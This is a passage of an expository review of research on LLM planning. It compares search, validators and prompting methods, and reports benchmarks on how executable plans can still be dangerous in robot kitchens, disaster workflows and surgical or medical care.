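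The first three columns of figures show accuracy on three sets of questions, averaged over four models from 2024 and two agent frameworks. A trap is a link that scores well but leads away from the answer.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Takes a trap at the first step | Recovers after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link at a time | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
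| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Beam search improved accuracy a little but followed the traps more often than choosing one link at a time did. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the differences between the basic methods disappeared, which is good evidence that early choices caused them. As the total number of tokens increased, beam search and simple lookahead soon levelled off, whereas FLARE kept improving at the same token totals.

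Training can also provide much of the benefit of search at answering time. In simulated household tasks, a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE and 61.3% for ordinary ReAct.

Reasoning models write out possible futures but may make little use of them. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a small board and turned 9,696 of their reasoning texts into trees of the moves they considered. At their deepest, the models looked an average of 1.0 to 3.5 moves ahead, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. A formula based only on the position after the next move predicted every model's choices better than one based on the whole tree. Tests that removed passages from the reasoning also suggested that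 the models made little use of the moves further ahead.

More reasoning effort still helped in this game. GPT-OSS-120B considered more moves and won more often at its high reasoning setting than at medium. Across models, those that considered more alternatives for the next move won more often, but looking further ahead made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues could analyse only models whose full reasoning is visible, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

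### Two planning abilities

If planning draws on more than one ability, extra effort might improve one without improving another. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern using *ACPBench Hard*, a benchmark of 1,040 open-ended questions, of eight types, that a planner has to be able to answer. The study tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families.

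Two abilities best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues call the first operational reasoning, which covers which actions are possible now and what they would change, such as whether the surgeon can inject dye and where it would go. They call the second structural enumeration, which covers what any sequence of actions could achieve and what every valid plan must pass through, such as whether every working leak test includes a moment when the clamp is on.

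In their model, the probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities and b₁ and b₂ are the demands of the question. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. Suppose θ₁ − b₁ is 3 and θ₂ − b₂ is −1. The factors are 0.95 and 0.27, and p is about 0.26. Raising θ₁ by two more points brings p only to 0.27, and no further improvement in θ₁ can lift it above that. Performance saturates although one ability keeps growing.

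Operational reasoning improved with model size and with longer reasoning, but structural enumeration stayed roughly flat. Seven of eight models did no better when they kept files of visited states and dead ends than when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

The evidence that there are exactly two abilities is moderate. Assuming two abilities instead of one raised the share of held-out answers predicted correctly from 84.7% to 86.1%. Supplying the missing enumeration gave mixed results. Given a complete list of reachable facts, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 56.9% to 70.0% on questions about reachable facts, but with a partial list it scored lower than with no list. Its score on facts that every plan must pass through fell from 53.8% to 52.3%, and its score on reachable actions rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%. A memory of past mistakes, which should mainly help operational reasoning, raised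 the score on those unavoidable facts to 65.4%. The second ability may therefore be a mixture of several skills. The study also included no proprietary models, so stronger models might not fit the pattern.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Planning performance could plateau because the model has not learned the procedure, searches too little, or does not check preconditions. Each cause should call for a different fix.

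| Explanation | Adding the procedure's structure | Adding search | Adding a validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure unknown | large gain | little gain | gain only if the reports supply the missing rule |
| Too little search | gain only if it shortens the search | large gain that grows with the budget | little gain, since legal steps can lead nowhere |
| Preconditions unchecked | little gain if the prompt already has the rules | little gain unless the search checks each step | large gain, even from plain rejections |

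The surgical results best fit the explanation that the models lack knowledge, because the step lists raised every model's score. Nobody has tried a search or a validator on the same surgical task, so the other explanations remain possible for these results.

In other cases, lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the invalid plans. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, gave DeepSeek V3 a complete map of two rooms on an eight-by-eight grid and asked for a route from one to the other. Only 16% of its direct answers stayed on the grid and out of the walls. Voting among five attempts raised this to 59%. Giving the model 20,000 characters of complete example routes raised it only to 21%, and just 9% of the routes reached the goal.

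The researchers then found the first illegal move in each practice route and added the correct list of legal moves from that square to the prompt. After 60 practice problems and about 2,000 characters of corrections, 89% of new routes were legal, and all the legal routes reached the goal. This supports the idea that the model had failed to apply rules it already had. But besides checking preconditions, the corrections restated parts of the map in a more usable form, and some pointed out moves that were legal but wasteful.

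The search explanation holds up only in part. Search helped when outcomes guided it, as in FLARE, and did not when the model's impressions of partial plans did, as in Tree of Thoughts. It also cannot explain failures where there is almost nothing to search. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, asked DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and GPT-oss 120B to push a single box to the end of a straight corridor. Accuracy declined once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that the models lose count of the squares. If the chance of a slip is p per square, a corridor of ℓ squares succeeds with probability

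(1 − p)^ℓ,

which for p = 0.02 is 60% at 25 squares and 13% at 100.

Access to a classical planner brought only modest gains, as one would expect if the model gives the planner the wrong corridor length. Twenty-five moves is not a general limit on planning, since GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps in a study by Corrêa and colleagues. Their prompts listed every object by name instead of drawing a map.

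Validators help a great deal, but simply rejecting a plan seems to contribute little. The household system GAVEL nearly doubled a small model's success by reporting its errors and the precondition that was not met. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested the parts of such reports separately in 50 text-based games. Reports that gave the place of the error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives raised success by 42 to 44 percentage points over raw error messages. Without the alternatives, most of the gain disappeared. A good validator therefore also gives the model knowledge, much as the surgical step lists did.

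When the prompt included the rules, most of the older models' failures were precondition violations, so the best explanation is that the models did not check preconditions. The strongest recent models need validators and other tools less. Gemini 3.1 Pro rivalled the best classical planner without any, so training can build in much of what these tools provide.

### Cause or description

Adding the step lists raised the surgical scores, so in one sense the open planning space caused the low scores. But the lists helped by giving the models information, not by blocking any steps. When a program restricted the models to legal moves in the 8-puzzle experiment, they solved no puzzles.

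The size of the space also doesn't explain why some models did better than others. When they were given the current step, all the surgical models had the same instructions and menu of steps, yet the best scored almost four times as high as the worst. All of these models were "under-constrained" in that they could write forbidden sequences, so the term doesn't explain why some wrote them so much more often.

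Missing constraints are an even weaker explanation for a plateau, since performance also stopped improving when the constraints were supplied. Beam search levelled off in networks where the model could choose only among real links, and structural enumeration stayed flat on questions that included all the rules.

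## What this means where a bad plan does harm

A plan that stops halfway can be worse than no plan. If a surgeon clamps the bowel for a leak test and the next step turns out to be impossible, the patient is left with a clamped bowel. A safe plan therefore has to be executable, but executable and even valid plans can still be dangerous, because a validator checks only the preconditions and the goal in its model of the task.

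### Valid plans that do harm

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, measured this gap with 12,279 planning tasks for robots. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can put the knife on the table or shut it in a drawer. Both plans achieve the goal, but the first leaves the knife within the child's reach.

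Each task has two versions in PDDL. The model receives a version that describes the situation but marks no action as dangerous. The other version adds a counter that goes up whenever an action is dangerous in the current state, such as when the robot puts a knife on a table next to a child. A validator runs the plan against both versions, and the plan is safe only if the counter is still zero at the end.

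Gemini 3 Pro failed to write a valid plan for only 0.4% of the 1,044 hardest tasks, but it wrote a dangerous plan for about 28% of them. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, was the safest of the 23 models, yet 19% of its working plans were dangerous, compared with 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of the dangerous plans lacked a protective step or used the wrong method. For example, a kitchen robot added salt to a dish without checking how salty it already was. Models were also less likely to avoid danger when the safe plan needed more steps than the dangerous one.

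Let F be the share of tasks for which a model's plan reaches the goal, and I the share for which its plan avoids danger, whether or not the plan works. The share S of plans that do both was close to the product

S ≈ F · I.

Among open models, F rose steeply with size, while I rose much less. From Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B, the share of tasks in which the model reached the goal rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, and the share in which it avoided danger rose from 41.4% to 52.0%. Larger models therefore wrote more safe plans mainly because more of their plans worked. By the same approximation, the share of tasks with a working but dangerous plan, F · (1 − I), rose from about 0.3% to about 25%. So better planning alone can increase the number of plans that would do harm if someone carried them out.

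This happens only partly because models don't recognise the dangers. In *CAPSafe* (2026), several models recognised more than 91% of unsafe actions when they saw each action by itself. Qwen3-32B, the best model overall at that task, reached a safety rate of only 51.65% when it wrote whole plans. The recognition task directs the model to the action it should check, but a model writing a plan has to check every step for danger without being prompted.

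### How small error rates add up

The formula for the corridor puzzles, (1 − p)^ℓ, applies to any procedure whose steps fail independently. A model that gets each of 25 steps right 98% of the time writes a fully correct plan only about 60% of the time. To get 95% of such plans fully right, it would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

The exact chance of a flawless plan is the product of each step's chance of being right, given that every earlier step was right. The simple calculation assumes that these chances are all the same, but real errors often cluster. If a model knows half of its procedures perfectly and gets 96% of the steps right in the others, it averages 98%, and about 68% of its 25-step plans are flawless, compared with about 60% under the simple calculation. Errors can also make later errors more likely, as in the running totals of Sinha and colleagues. In that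 case, an average over all steps understates how accurate the model is when every earlier step was right.

Travel plans show how much the grouping of errors matters. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for multi-day itineraries, timed to the minute and with a full budget. The models had to look up trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and opening hours in a database. A program checked each itinerary against eight categories of common sense, such as opening hours, travel times and correct sums, and against all of the user's requests. A failure in any one category spoils the plan.

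The best model in the January 2026 study, GPT-5.2, passed 88.5% of the common-sense categories and met all the user's requests in 83.3% of cases, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. The March 2026 leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page adds Claude Opus 4.6, which had slightly lower average scores but got 61.5% of the plans fully correct. The fourth column of the table shows the results expected if a model's failures were independent and the eight categories were equally hard.

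| Model | Common-sense categories passed | All user requests met | Fully right if independent | Fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 24% | 61.5% |

Where a single fault can do harm, the share of flawless plans matters more than the average score. GPT-5.2's failures were spread across its plans almost as widely as if each had occurred independently, so most of its plans had at least one. Claude's failures were concentrated in a minority of its plans, which makes it a much better choice for someone who wants to use the plans, even though its average scores are lower.

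Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also examined 80 failed travel plans by an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The most common problem, with 101 instances, was decisions that did not fit together, such as overlapping activities. The second most common, with 86 instances, was breaking constraints that the user had not stated, such as by booking four seats on a flight with two left. Scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven.

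### Failures that nobody notices in time

*SIMMER* deals with worse harms than a spoiled holiday, using a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Six models wrote plans for 100 dishes, averaging about 27 actions per dish. The prompt described every object and gave the preconditions and effects of every action.

The benchmark separates failures by when they show. An immediate failure happens when an action's precondition isn't met, as when a robot tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. In a latent failure, every action succeeds but the plan still does harm. For example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board and serves them raw, with bacteria from the chicken on them. To detect latent failures, the simulator tracks which objects have touched each other and, after the last step, checks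 for contaminated, unwashed or uncooked food and for appliances that are still on.

*SIMMER* calls a latent failure irreversible if no later action can repair it. Forgotten salt can go into the soup later, but washing a contaminated cutting board does not clean the vegetables already cut on it. Whether a failure is irreversible also depends partly on the goal. The simulator accepts contaminated food if the robot cooks it afterwards, which is possible for a stir-fry but not for a salad.

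The table shows the percentage of plans without any failure, followed by the percentage with at least one failure of each kind.

| Model | No failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 45 |

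The first column makes the models look worse than they would in a real kitchen. Most immediate failures came from ignoring the robot's physical limits, mainly that it can hold only one thing at a time. A human cook following the plan would put one item down before picking up another. The latent failures are harder to excuse because a human cook who followed those plans would also make guests ill.

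Latent failures cluster too. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.06 per plan. If they were spread at random, about 65% of plans would have at least one, but only 29% did, and those plans averaged nearly four each. One dirty cutting board can contaminate several foods, and the simulator may count each food as a separate failure.

Two annotators sorted the latent failures by cause. Most arose because the model failed to track how a property such as contamination passes from one object to another. Others came from precautions that recipes omit, like washing eggshells. In the remaining cases, the model stopped tracking the state of the kitchen once the dish was ready and left out closing steps, such as turning off the oven or shutting the fridge.

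### Feedback and foresight

A common remedy for bad plans is to let an agent act step by step and correct its mistakes. This works only for failures that the agent can detect. The table compares methods for GPT-5.4 by average failures per plan.

| Method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Plans without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Acting step by step (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
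| Acting step by step (Inner Monologue) | 0.28 | 1.91 | 0.81 | 15% |
| Revising a draft with a checklist | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Predicting effects before each step | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

In *SIMMER*, using ReAct almost eliminated immediate failures, which made the agent look more competent, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan. The simulator returned an error when an action was impossible, but never when it was unhygienic. The extra actions the agent took to recover from errors also gave it more chances to contaminate something. Step-by-step agents like this one had already done badly in the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, where the best solved 40% of the tasks.

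The most successful method was a longer prompt. Before each step, the model had to state what the robot was holding, whether the action's preconditions were met, what the action would change, and whether it created a hazard. It also had to check the state of the kitchen at the end. With this prompt, the share of flawless plans rose from 13% to 54%. If errors were independent, the accuracy of each action would have risen from about 93% to about 98%.

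Some of this gain has other causes. GPT-5.4 wrote its original plans at a low reasoning setting and the improved ones at a high setting. Claude Opus 4.6, whose share of flawless plans rose from 11% to 52%, used extended thinking only for the improved plans. The prompt also names hazards that the simulator checks for, including the shared cutting board.

DeepSeek V3.2 gives a cleaner comparison because its settings stayed the same. Its share of flawless plans rose from 1% to 26%, so the prompt itself can help a lot. Even with that prompt, the two smallest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B, still wrote almost no flawless plans. Translating the tasks for a classical planner failed on all 100 dishes.

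### Emergency workflows

In an emergency, a plan may be a series of calls to specialised programs, with later calls using the output of earlier ones. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 233 tasks that require such plans, with 26 tools for jobs like forecasting rain, predicting flood depth and assessing damage to buildings. Many of the tools sound alike. For example, one detects objects in fog and another in low light. Choosing the wrong tool can make the rest of the plan useless.

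Fourteen models tried the tasks with five prompting methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, 73.39%. It was nearly perfect on one-step tasks but got only 53% to 61% of four-step tasks right, depending on the prompting method. Compounding errors alone don't explain this drop, since even 95% accuracy per step would give 81% over four steps. Each step must have been harder in the longer workflows, perhaps because the model also had to pass the right data from step to step.

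Chen, Yin and colleagues recorded only the first error in each failed plan. With four of the five methods, that error was most often a wrong tool (50% to 58%), followed by wrong inputs or outputs (29% to 35%). Unnecessary steps that sounded relevant, a kind of intrusion, made up 11% to 16%, and wrong links between steps made up less than 2%.

Nobody ran these workflows. A program compared each one with a single reference and counted any difference as a failure, so it may have rejected some workable alternatives. The study therefore cannot show how a generated plan would perform in a flood, and Chen, Yin and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence that such systems are ready for use.

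### Plans that doctors reviewed

Medicine has better evidence because specialists have examined what models recommend. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much harm taking or omitting each one would cause. A program then matched each model's advice to these ratings.

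Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The grading program often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it. A physician might well have filled some of these gaps.

Wijetunga, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at surgical care more directly in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases*. Two vascular surgeons and two trainees invented 42 patients and judged the plans that three models from 2025 made for them.

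| Model | Average score | Unsafe plans | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 7.1% | 715 |
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 11.9% | 664 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 83.5% | 23.8% | 951 |

The panel called a plan unsafe if any recommendation could reasonably lead to serious harm, however good the rest was. The most common fault, with six instances, was actively warming a leg or arm that had suddenly lost its blood supply. Four plans recommended stopping all antiplatelet drugs, which help to prevent clots, in stroke patients waiting for surgery on a neck artery. Others left out treatments such as a drug against clotting or an operation to relieve pressure in a limb.

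Longer answers were more often unsafe, as each recommendation is another chance for error. Every extra 100 words raised the odds of an unsafe plan by about a third, after adjusting for the score and the type of illness. That estimate is rough because the study included fewer than 20 unsafe plans. The panel agreed on its verdicts in discussion and did not score the plans blind, so it may have known which model wrote each one.

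Eight experts came to a similar verdict on GPT-4o's answers to questions about keyhole surgery on the hip in *ChatGPT delivers mostly satisfactory but occasionally inaccurate and potentially unsafe answers*. No patient was treated according to a model's plan in any of these three studies, so they show only what experts thought would happen.

### A plan that a robot carried out

In *LL-MAROCO*, Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm cut a resin model of a skull according to instructions from GPT-4. Technicians first planned the cuts, GPT-4 wrote the sequence of robot movements, and another program turned the text into exact paths. The robot started only after someone had approved GPT-4's text.

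The robot completed 87% of its attempts to free the upper jaw and 92% of its attempts to reshape the chin. It failed when parts got in each other's way, when its joints reached their limits, or when it strayed more than 2 mm from the path, which made it stop automatically. These were failures of movement, and because people had already approved the instructions, the completion rates do not show how often GPT-4 wrote a bad plan. Fifty surgeons also rated the system, but they had only watched a video.

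Unlike resin, a living patient bleeds, and the robot would also have to keep up with the surgical team. *RoboAssist* (2026), a planner for a humanoid surgical assistant, addresses this by making the robot's tasks depend on evidence of the team's progress. Such a rule could keep an assistant from handing over the dye before it has seen the clamp go on. When the evidence changes, the planner revises only the part of the plan that depends on it.

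### What each check catches

Validators, human reviewers and trial runs detect different faults. The table sets out what one can expect of each.

| Fault | Validator | Expert reviewer | Trial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible step | yes, if its model includes the precondition | often, but easy to miss in a long plan | yes, the run stops |
| Missing protective step | only if someone wrote a rule for it | yes, if the reviewer looks for it | rarely, since the run succeeds |
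| Missing closing step | only if the goal covers the final state | yes, if the reviewer looks for it | only if someone inspects the result |
| Harmful extra step | only if a rule forbids it | usually, because it is on the page | only if the harm shows |
| Wrong facts about the case | no | yes, if the reviewer knows the case | sometimes |

A validator applies its rules consistently, but it can catch only the errors those rules cover. The one in *SIMMER* catches contaminated salad because its makers wrote down how contamination spreads. The surgical rules are incomplete, since the steps listed for the leak test leave out removing the clamp afterwards. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds weaknesses at every stage: the written requirements may be wrong, the formal model may be inaccurate, and a system that blocks single unsafe actions may still allow an unsafe task.

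Trial runs are good at exposing steps that cannot work, as the ReAct agent's results show, but poor at exposing rare dangers. If a plan leads to an accident in 5% of runs, ten runs will pass without one about 60% of the time. A trial also has to take place where failure is harmless, such as in a simulator or on a resin skull, and it can reveal only the harms that occur there.

Using several checks helps most when they miss different faults. If a validator misses 20% of faults and a reviewer misses 30%, together they miss 6%, as long as their misses are independent. But a reviewer who works from the same incomplete list as the validator will overlook the same omissions. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect among models. Teams of models from different companies gave better medical advice than models that reviewed work by other models from the same company, though the final reviewer also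 had to be a strong model.

### Reviewing a fluent plan

A reviewer can see and question a harmful step, but a missing step is harder to notice because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one. People also tend to check a system less closely the better it usually performs, and clinicians often have little time. Using another model as the reviewer is not a simple solution, since most of the models that judged surgical plans approved ones whose only fault was the order of the steps.

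Reviewers would probably benefit from listing the required steps before they read the plan, then looking for each one. Fox and colleagues found that model judges could detect omissions in clinical notes when they worked in this order. Reviewers could also mark every irreversible step and confirm its preconditions separately, just before the team carries it out. They can check the end of the plan for anything left switched on, open, clamped or inside the patient. If a model helps with the review, it is better used to flag gaps than to fill them, judging by how poorly models repaired damaged laboratory protocols.

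### The case for using drafts anyway

People write and follow plans imperfectly too. Many surgeons skip the anatomical check before dividing the duct in gallbladder removal, and Li and colleagues cite similar gaps between protocol and practice in other specialties. *SIMMER* includes no plans by human cooks, so its low scores do not show that models are more dangerous than people. Wu and colleagues did compare models' medical advice with doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, more than any model's advice. Imperfect advice may therefore be better than none when a specialist is months away.

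Written rules can also be wrong. Li and colleagues note that a surgeon may divide the omentum before making the stomach pouch, although the standard order is the reverse. A validator that enforced the standard order would reject a good operation, and one that allowed only listed steps would reject useful additions. In more than half of the vascular cases, each model suggested something helpful that was missing from the panel's answer sheet, such as the vitamin thiamine for a patient who drank alcohol regularly.

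The best evidence for checked drafts is a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those restricted to conventional resources. They still scored lower than many models working alone, largely because they left out good advice that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than both, evidently because the physicians and the model had missed different things.

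The study scored written plans, however, and better plans may not make patients healthier. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of how surgeons use these systems, found mixed results and little evidence of lasting benefit to patients.
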